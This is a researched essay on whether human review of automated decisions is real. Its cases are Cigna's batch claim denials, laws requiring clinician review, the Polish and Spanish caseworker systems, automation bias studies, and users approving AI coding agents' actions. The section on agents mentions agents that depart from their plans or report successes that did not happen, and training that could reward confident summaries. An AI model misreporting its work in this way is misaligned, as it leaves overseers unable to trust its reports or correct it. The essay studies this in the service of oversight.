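A skeuomorph is an object that keeps the look of an older one without its function, like an electric candle with plastic drips of wax. A signature on a refusal letter can work in much the same way. The letter is a less clear case than a chatbot because a real clerk signed it, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow for cases where people correctly believe a human is present but may be wrong about what that person does.

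They see two harms in the mismatch. A person who believes that a professional has weighed their case may not contest the result, or may argue against a judgement that nobody made. Citizens also lose the chance to decide whether they want a kind of decision automated, because they don't know that it already is. An openly automated refusal would avoid both harms, even if it were no more accurate. But organisations have a motive to keep up the appearance of human review, because some customers dislike dealing with machines.

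### Cigna's batch denials

The best-documented example of this kind of signature is from the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The article is based on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

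When a doctor bills Cigna for certain tests, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the pair is on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the software pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former staff said that the directors signed denials in batches without opening any patient file. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

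The documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputes this average, but the volume alone suggests that reviews were brief. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 seven-hour working days would have a little over eight seconds for each claim. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would take about twelve years.

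Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified.

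#### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls PxDx a simple sorting process that speeds up payment. According to the company, it covers about 50 low-cost procedures, the software pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all claims. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes untreated because of it. The doctor who sent the bill can resubmit it with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't charge the patient for a denied claim. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

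Some of this is persuasive. If a clinic bills for a chemical peel under a diagnosis that the plan never covers, a doctor may have little to add to a rule that other doctors wrote in advance. But then there is little point in having a doctor sign the denial, except that many states require one. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a class action over PxDx, Cigna's lawyers stated that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The software had already compared most of this. A director could notice a faulty match from this information, but could not have learned why van Terheyden's doctor ordered the test.

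Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The scorecard would have shown that a director who opened patient files cleared far fewer cases than colleagues who did not. This doesn't prove that directors were pressured, and Cigna denies any incentive to refuse payment.

#### Why a real review would have cost more than the claims

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the PxDx list cost about as much, so it used to be cheaper for Cigna to pay for them than to deny the claims.

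In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Having a medical director review each of those claims individually, at even $200 a claim, would have cost more than the refusals saved.

The old requirement therefore protected patients by making small refusals unprofitable, which had little to do with a doctor's insight. Review loses this friction role when a doctor can sign 50 denials with one click. An appeal restores some of the friction, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

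No trial has yet tested the competing accounts. In March 2025 the federal court in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because they could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. It let them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and broken California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

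### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Since 2024, American lawmakers have tried to prevent token review in health insurance. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes an early measure, a federal rule for Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans for older Americans, that took effect in January 2024. Under the rule, insurers may use algorithms, but a health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds, and the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances.

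The patients suing Cigna rely on a California rule that only a competent clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's later *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, even in part.

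Some of Cigna's defences would be weak under this text. It covers reviews done after treatment, and it covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it doesn't matter whether matching codes counts as AI. A medical director who sees only codes and a policy has no clinical history to consider, although an insurer could argue that the history isn't "applicable" to a routine screening test.

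A law from the Arizona Legislature (2025), in force since July 2026, addresses batch signing more directly. Before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds, its medical director must "individually review the denial", exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 denials with one click would seem to violate this. Clicking through them one by one might too, but someone would have to prove that the director exercised no judgement between clicks.

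Other states use wording that is easier to satisfy. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Georgia forbids coverage decisions based "solely" on AI or other software, and Iowa forbids AI as the "sole basis" for refusing a request. A token signature may be enough to satisfy such rules, as it may be under a literal reading of the GDPR's Article 22. Utah requires independent medical judgement, which is closer to Arizona's requirement.

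Neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of reviews per doctor. An older California provision might have some of the same effect as such limits. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A doctor who signs 60,000 refusals a month would need to be reachable about each one.

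A pending case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, will show how courts treat a more advanced system. The families of elderly patients allege that the company used an AI model to override treating physicians and cut off care. They also allege that the model had a 90 per cent error rate and that the company knew this. In February 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, a federal court in Minnesota rejected part of UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case and allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed. The court excused the patients from finishing the Medicare appeals process first because the delay could cause many of them irreparable harm. If a contract promises that clinicians will decide, a token reviewer may breach it even where no AI law applies.

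### Staff who could change the result in Poland and Spain

The same pattern can appear in public agencies that have no motive to refuse payment. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk asked each person a set of standard questions and entered the answers, and a computer calculated the profile. The clerk was allowed to change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

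Unlike Cigna's doctors, the clerks did not lack information, because they had just interviewed the person. Lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors seem to explain more. Clerks gave both among their reasons for leaving the profile alone, along with a belief that the computer was objective. The government had presented the system as a way to match support to need, and abolished it in 2019 after criticism from auditors and a defeat in the constitutional court.

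Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire after the woman's report, and the software returns a risk level that determines how much police protection she gets. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in its external audit (2022) that officers kept the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases.

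Officers had the authority to raise a score they thought too low, but not to lower one they thought too high. This is a sensible precaution where a mistake can be fatal. But raising a score committed the police to more patrols and staff, so an officer who did so created work for colleagues. Accepting a low score required no explanation, and if the woman was later attacked, the officer could say that the official system had assessed the risk as low.

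Cigna's doctors lacked information, the Polish clerks had reason to fear their supervisors, and the Spanish officers could correct an error in only one direction. More time per case would not have solved any of these problems by itself. The evidence doesn't prove that the Polish clerks or the Spanish officers should have changed many more results, but if they should have, these problems may explain why they didn't.

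### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software along the way. A coding agent asked to fix a fault in a website might search the files, edit some of them, install a software package, run tests and try again if they fail. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. The user therefore reviews a stream of small actions while the work is under way, rather than one finished decision about one person.

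A request that looks trivial can be dangerous in context. Deleting a folder is fine if it holds temporary files, but disastrous if an earlier step put the only copy of the customer records there. To tell the difference, the user has to remember what the agent has done, what it plans to do next and why. The user also wants the website fixed, and every careful check delays that.

Users who face approval requests all day tend to stop reading them, which developers and researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The figure doesn't measure how many of those actions deserved approval, but Anthropic treated fatigue as a problem. It introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the actions, so most no longer need human approval.

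Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a less gloomy picture of what users do. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They may have moved from being in the loop to being on it, watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, or they may give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

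#### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Users do less of the work, so they know less about its current state and gradually lose practice, but they still have to step in on the rare occasions when the agent fails.

Their explanation starts with the amount of material an agent produces. Plans, reasoning, commands and results appear faster than anyone can read them, and some disappear as the work moves on, so users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable most of the time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or reports a success that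 did not happen, which is when the developer is needed.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it in a deployed agent. Developers often use human approval to judge and train their systems. A tired user approves quickly, especially if the agent gives a short and confident summary. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries over ones that would make the user stop and check, and later users will find it even harder to notice a problem. This risk follows fairly directly from using approval as a training signal, and developers could look for it in their own data.

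#### Six groups of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the companies that develop agents and for the organisations that use them. They sort these into six groups:

- **Strategic friction** makes the user think before agreeing. The user might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- **Decision design** reserves human attention for actions that need it. The agent works freely within set limits, and the user reviews related changes together.
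- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs that attention is failing, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant.
- **Training and exercises** keep up the user's own skills, partly through regular work without the agent.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people who are competent to do it, don't benefit from approving the output, and have no productivity target that punishes scrutiny.

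Friction makes each review take longer, so an organisation should probably use decision design to cut the number of approvals first, then add friction only to those that remain. Suppose a task involves 300 actions. If the user has to think about each one for a minute, the reviews take five hours, and doing the task without the agent might be quicker. If the agent stops only for the 12 actions that delete data, spend money or send something outside the company, the user can review each for five minutes and finish in an hour.

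The weak point is the list of 12, because somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of action are dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can list all the ways a flexible agent might fail. Reviewing the finished changes together would catch some of what the list misses, but too late to prevent irreversible damage.

Monitoring creates a different problem, because a record of how long each reviewer looks at each request also shows how fast each employee works. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use it for performance evaluation, and Cigna's scorecards illustrate what that might look like. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also leave a request open for a minute without reading it, then approve it.

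Much of the research behind these remedies comes from aviation, medicine and simpler software, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of the full set with AI agents. They also expect resistance, because early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

#### Objections to the diagnosis

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for users to form stable habits. Anthropic's finding about interruptions gives the objection some support, but a user who interrupts more often may still do so at the wrong moments.

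Better tools can solve only part of the problem. Some people think better explanations and clearer logs would be enough, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and include several tools among their own remedies. But an explanation gives reviewers more to read, and it can be wrong or make them too trusting. Tools also can't shorten a ten-hour shift or give the job to somebody who understands the code.

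A more radical objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no approval. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always make some choices that somebody considers wrong. The objection is stronger for routine actions than they acknowledge. If an agent has edited temporary files correctly thousands of times, asking a human to approve the next edit adds almost no safety and uses up the reviewer's attention. The objection is much weaker for making a payment or deleting a database, where one failure can outweigh all the time saved.

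Role design may be the hardest remedy to apply to coding agents, because the person who approves the actions is usually the person who wants the result. A company could ask a second programmer to approve the few dangerous actions. That programmer would have no deadline that depended on the answer, but would know less about the task and need time to catch up before each decision.

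## How a machine's recommendation changes human judgement

A recommendation affects how people look at the evidence, even when nothing prevents them from reviewing a case properly. Suppose a benefits agency's caseworkers have plenty of time for each file, can open all the records and telephone the claimant, and may change any result without asking a manager. Some of them will still make mistakes that they would have avoided without the software.

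The best-known effect is automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions. Green describes two forms of it. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a claimant enters a monthly rent as a weekly one, and a caseworker who would once have spotted the mistake approves the claim because the software hasn't flagged it. An error of commission happens when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the software recommends stopping a benefit because of a high income, but the payslips in the file show that an employer paid three months of late wages at once. The caseworker reads the payslips and stops the benefit anyway.

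Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because nobody has much reason to reopen a claim that both the software and the caseworker approved, whereas a claimant whose benefit was stopped may complain.

A low override rate is weak evidence of this bias by itself, so researchers have to examine cases where the software was wrong and the person could have known. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

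### Why a reliable system is hard to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check that the machine is doing it properly. Green applies this to algorithms that predict more accurately than people do, and argues that judging such a prediction is harder than making one.

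Suppose a caseworker who works alone decides 80 out of 100 claims correctly, the software decides 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each claim has only two possible answers, the two will disagree on about 26 claims. The caseworker will be right about eight of these and the software about 18.

If the caseworker overrides the software at every disagreement, they catch eight of its ten errors (the hit rate) but wrongly reject 18 of its 90 correct outputs (the false-alarm rate). The agency ends up with 80 correct decisions, when accepting every output would have given it 90. If the software improves to 99 correct answers out of 100, the two disagree on about 21 claims, and the caseworker is right about fewer than one of them on average. A caseworker who learns from this will stop overriding the software, which is sensible on most days but disastrous if the software breaks, because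 the caseworker will no longer correct its errors.

The calculation assumes that the person and the software judge the same evidence. A caseworker who has telephoned the claimant and heard about the late wages has information that the software lacks, and should trust their own answer on that claim. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it, as when someone compares a figure on the screen with a payslip. Green's argument is strongest for risk scores, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss a court date next month.

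When people can't check a machine's output quickly, they tend to redo the whole task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to find the mistakes in 82 exam answers graded by an AI model. Many participants rechecked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Time pressure explains part of this, since they had less than 15 seconds for each answer. They felt better about other approaches, such as working out where the AI tended to award points unfairly or concentrating on borderline grades. But choosing cases this way requires knowing how the system usually fails.

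### Doctors with a failing heart-sound aid

A trial published in November 2026 tested what doctors do when an AI system that has worked well begins to fail (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers call the 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

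In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were correct, then six of the next ten, then five, and in the last ten every recommendation was wrong. The participants also saw a visual trace of each sound, which in the last ten came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers, so their first answers show how well people did without help.

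In the first block of ten recordings, participants were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, so participants must have rejected some good advice. As the AI got worse, they overrode some of its errors and were more accurate than it was. But their accuracy still fell, to 58 per cent in the last block, and from the second block onwards it was lower than that of people working unaided. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, because half the sounds in each block were abnormal.

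Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The participants who answered first were as accurate unaided at the end as at the beginning, but they became less confident in those first answers. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people began to doubt themselves because they kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system. This self-doubt would have been justified if the 96 per cent figure had still been true.

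The trial has limits. Participants didn't examine patients and couldn't ask colleagues, the reliability always fell in the same order, and real faults may be subtler or intermittent. The researchers also can't separate the effect of ten wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched traces. However, participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each sound as often as they liked, whereas a busy ward would be noisier and leave less time for replaying sounds.

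### Losing the skill to take over

A single session is too short for anyone to forget what a heart murmur sounds like, but Bainbridge's other irony concerns people who lose practice over years. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who oversee AI agents.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 observational study at several centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a risk that doctors lose skill after working with such a system. Schlicker and colleagues cite the study when raising the concern that prolonged reliance on accurate AI erodes manual skill and confidence. Because the study was observational, other changes during the same period could explain some of the effect. A firmer test would assign some doctors to work with AI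 and others without it, then compare how the two groups perform unaided.

Much of the other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people show less brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence of whether a reviewer will catch an error a year later. Their concern about beginners is easier to connect to oversight. A caseworker who joined the agency after the software arrived may never have assessed a claim alone, and so may never have developed the skill to do it.

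### Risk scores change what people weigh

A score can also influence people who don't follow it blindly, by changing what they think matters. A pretrial risk score, for example, measures only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty, job, family and ability to prepare a defence.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked whether a score only improves people's estimates of risk or also leads them to give risk more weight in their decisions. The two effects are hard to tell apart. If a judge sees a score of 60 per cent and detains the defendant, the judge may have raised their estimate of the risk, or may have kept the same estimate and become less willing to accept that risk.

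Green and Chen ran an online experiment with 2,140 Americans who were not chosen for professional experience. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Some saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommended decision, and some did not. In each group, three quarters made decisions and one quarter estimated the risk, because asking the same person to do both would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. The researchers then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

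With that estimate held constant, any remaining difference between people who saw the score and people who did not comes from how they weighed risk. For pretrial decisions, Green and Chen's statistical model can be written as follows, where *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points:

- without a score, log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*r*
- with a score, log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

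The larger multiplier in the second line means that each extra bit of perceived risk had more effect on people who had seen a score. Converted to probabilities, the models for the two settings give roughly these results:

| Decision | Perceived risk | Chance of a negative decision without a score | With a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain before trial | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain before trial | 60% | 70% | 79% |
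| Reject a loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |
| Reject a loan | 50% | 24% | 46% |

In the loan setting, the score improved people's estimates of risk and lowered them from an average of 38.5 per cent to 24.3 per cent. It also made people more cautious at nearly every level of risk. Simulations suggested that the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent if the score had changed only the estimates. With the added caution, it rose to 23.2 per cent.

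The pretrial result is more mixed. In the simulations, the new weighting reduced detention for both Black and white defendants and made decisions match later outcomes slightly better. But detention fell more for white defendants, because Black defendants were more often perceived as high risk, so the gap between the two detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Green and Chen object that the change amounts to a new policy that nobody debated or approved, though somebody who thinks judges pay too little attention to risk might welcome it.

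The participants could not have reported this effect themselves. Those who saw a score said afterwards that decisions should depend *less* on risk, compared with those who saw none. A reviewer who sincerely reports that the score was one factor among many may therefore be wrong, which is a problem for laws whose application depends on how much weight people give an output.

The participants were members of the public whose decisions had no consequences, and the perceived risks came from other people's estimates. Judges may behave differently, though Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Showing the judges a risk assessment made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a well-off one. The experiment can't show whether the assessment improved the judges' estimates or changed their priorities, but it suggests that professional training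 doesn't fully protect against such effects.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Human review is often meant to correct bias in software, but reviewers can also add their own. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online participants estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants and earned more for accurate answers. All participants read a short profile of each defendant that included race, and some also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

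The model was about as good as those used in American courts. Given one defendant who later broke the terms of release and one who did not, it ranked the first as riskier about 67 per cent of the time. People who saw its scores still made worse predictions than the model did alone. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. The caseworker in the earlier calculation needed to know when to overrule a recommendation, which these participants apparently could not judge.

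To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared average estimates from people who had seen it with those from people who had not:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) ÷ (score − estimate without score)

The designers had excluded race from the model, but participants still used its risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. A score's influence is measured by how far it moves people's estimates towards it. If people estimate a defendant's risk at 40 per cent without help, and those shown a score of 60 per cent settle on 50 per cent, its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black, and 21.5 per cent less likely to estimate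 one below it.

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for a related pattern, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second study produced the same result. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

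A further study with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to verify. If they are right, selective adherence depends partly on what has recently been in the news, and it is unclear how long officials' alertness lasts.

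The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether people correct an AI system's bias. Its researchers asked human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. The professionals were about as likely to follow one as the other, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, though the professionals' own preferences still affected the results. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

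This is probably the most relevant of these experiments for employers and banks, because the participants did such work for a living. It's also the least surprising, because one discriminatory recommendation looks much like a fair one, and there may be ordinary reasons to prefer the other candidate. A reviewer who handles one application at a time never sees the pattern, which becomes visible across hundreds of decisions.

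### People also reject good advice

Green and Chen also cite research on "algorithm aversion", the finding that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. An agency therefore can't rely on its staff to defer to a machine even when its recommendation is good.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people made numerical estimates about an image and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. They relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Researchers asked to predict the result had expected the reverse.

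The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly, who used the advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. A human reviewer is usually an expert with their own opinion, so these two exceptions may matter more for oversight than the general preference.

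The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that agree with what they already thought. In child welfare, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

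Some of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people don't trust an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert, while Schlicker and colleagues found that people working with a faulty system do worse than people working alone. Both findings can be true, because a caseworker might follow the same bad advice whether it came from an algorithm or a senior colleague, and the claimant would lose the benefit in either case.

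The same person can make both kinds of error. Participants in the heart-sound trial rejected good advice on the first ten recordings and accepted bad advice on the last ten, so telling them to trust the AI more would have helped at first and hurt later. They needed a way to tell good advice from bad, which most of the usual remedies don't provide.

### Explanations, warnings and training

Policies that call for meaningful review often require the reviewer to understand how the system reached its result. But in some of the experiments Green reviews, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions. In others, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, or when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

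An explanation normally lists reasons in favour of an output, so it may work more like an argument than a check. It is probably more useful if it is specific enough to verify. Given "High risk because March income was three times February's", a caseworker can look at the March payslip and easily find the late wages, but "High risk because of income history" gives them nothing specific to look up. Schlicker and colleagues still recommend explanations, along with signs of how uncertain the system is, as cues that could help doctors notice a fault, although their trial tested neither.

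One simple safeguard is to warn people that a tool can be wrong. When Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing, it required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the scores. Green argues that this gives judges contradictory guidance, since the court praised risk assessments as reliable while warning that they may contain errors and bias. Judges must also still decide whether the tool is wrong about a particular defendant.

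The research Green cites also found that automation bias persists when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. The heart-sound trial is consistent with this. Participants knew from the start that the AI was imperfect, and in the last ten recordings the mismatched traces gave them a specific sign of trouble, yet they did not reliably override the AI. A warning about particular cases, such as "this recording is unlike those used in training", might work better than a general one. But the system would have to detect the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a broken system may fail to do so.

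According to the studies Green cites, training can reduce some parts of automation bias but does not remove it. Training could make a doctor better at hearing murmurs, or better at recognising the circumstances in which the AI misidentifies them. Greater skill at the task itself may not be enough, since experience made no difference to the results in the heart-sound trial, and Logg and colleagues' professional forecasters used advice less well than lay people did. Faas and colleagues' participants asked for insight into the AI's abilities, which is closer to learning when the AI fails. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest training that makes the overseer's role explicit, but nobody in their trial had received such training.

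### Deciding before seeing the answer

In theory, the most promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation. A caseworker who has already recorded "pay" has read the file and formed a reason, so should be harder to sway with a bad score. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing, because they force people to think when they might otherwise accept the answer they are given.

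Green cites two earlier studies in which cognitive forcing improved how people worked with algorithms. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance on AI. The other study is Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

Schlicker and colleagues expected to confirm this and had preregistered their hypothesis, but they found no overall benefit. In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first got 52 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation at the start. This difference might be due to chance. There were only 24 people in each group and their scores varied widely, so a rough calculation gives a range for the difference from slightly below zero to about 27 percentage points.

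Each recording had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer in the last block gave up a correct one. Some participants switched even though they had listened to the heart and recorded the correct classification. The mismatched traces can't explain the switch, because participants saw the same traces when they gave their first answers. Those who switched seem to have gathered the right evidence and then given it too little weight.

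Deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation may help when people haven't thought about a case, but do little when they have thought about it and believe the machine is more likely to be right. That would explain why the results differ, although nobody has tested it directly. The system's reputation might matter too. A doctor who had heard that it was "96 per cent accurate in validation, not yet checked in this hospital" might have been more reluctant to change a first answer.

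Caseworkers who assess every claim before they see the score also have more work, because they do everything they did before the agency bought the software and then compare the two answers. Schlicker and colleagues point out that this could preserve skills, which may justify the extra work. An agency could keep its staff in practice by asking for an independent answer on one claim in ten, chosen at random, but caseworkers would still see the score first on the other nine.

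## When people overrule the algorithm: evidence from courts and child welfare

An override helps if the system was wrong and does harm if it was right. In a decision with only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a benefit, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right answer, and rejecting a right one always produces a mistake. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the effect of a reviewer's overrides is

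change in accuracy = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

where *d* is the share of all cases that the reviewer overrides, and *q* is the share of those overrides in which the system was wrong. The change is positive only if *q* is more than one half. A reviewer who falls short of that does more damage the more often they intervene.

### Fixing 80 decisions and spoiling 90

Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A reviewer with a seemingly good hit rate of 80 per cent and false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would fix 80 of the 100 errors but wrongly change 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions would fall from 900 to 890. In the formula, *d* is 0.17 and *q* is 80 out of 170, or about 0.47.

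The software produces nine correct outputs for every error, so the reviewer breaks even only with a hit rate nine times the false-alarm rate. This one manages eight times. The same reviewer would be very useful with worse software and a menace with better software:

| Software errors in 1,000 claims | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Correct decisions without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
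| 10 | 8 | 99 | 990 | 899 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 900 | 890 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 800 | 880 |

In practice the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. Suppose the agency thinks that wrongly refusing a family is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, and counts an improper payment as one unit of harm. If all 170 overrides in the original example turn refusals into payments, the reviewer corrects 80 wrongful refusals but makes 90 improper payments, which prevents 240 units of harm and causes 90. If all 170 turn payments into refusals, the reviewer prevents 80 units and causes 270. Accuracy falls by ten decisions either way, but most people would want to keep the first reviewer and stop the second. With these weights, overrides towards payment reduce harm if *q* exceeds 25 per cent, while overrides towards refusal do so only if it exceeds 75 per cent.

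Judges can also err in either direction, by detaining someone who would have come back for trial or by releasing someone who commits a crime. People disagree about how many needless detentions are as bad as one such release. Whether judges override the algorithm to detain or to release people therefore matters as much as how often they override it.

### Reforms that judges overruled

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, partly because its growing jails and prisons were straining the state budget. The law made immediate release without a secured money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges kept the final decision. The economist Megan Stevenson first studied the reform by following release rates before and after it.

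If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) for the American Constitution Society. The actual rise was four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years the rate was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without a money bond to only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 per cent and others to almost none.

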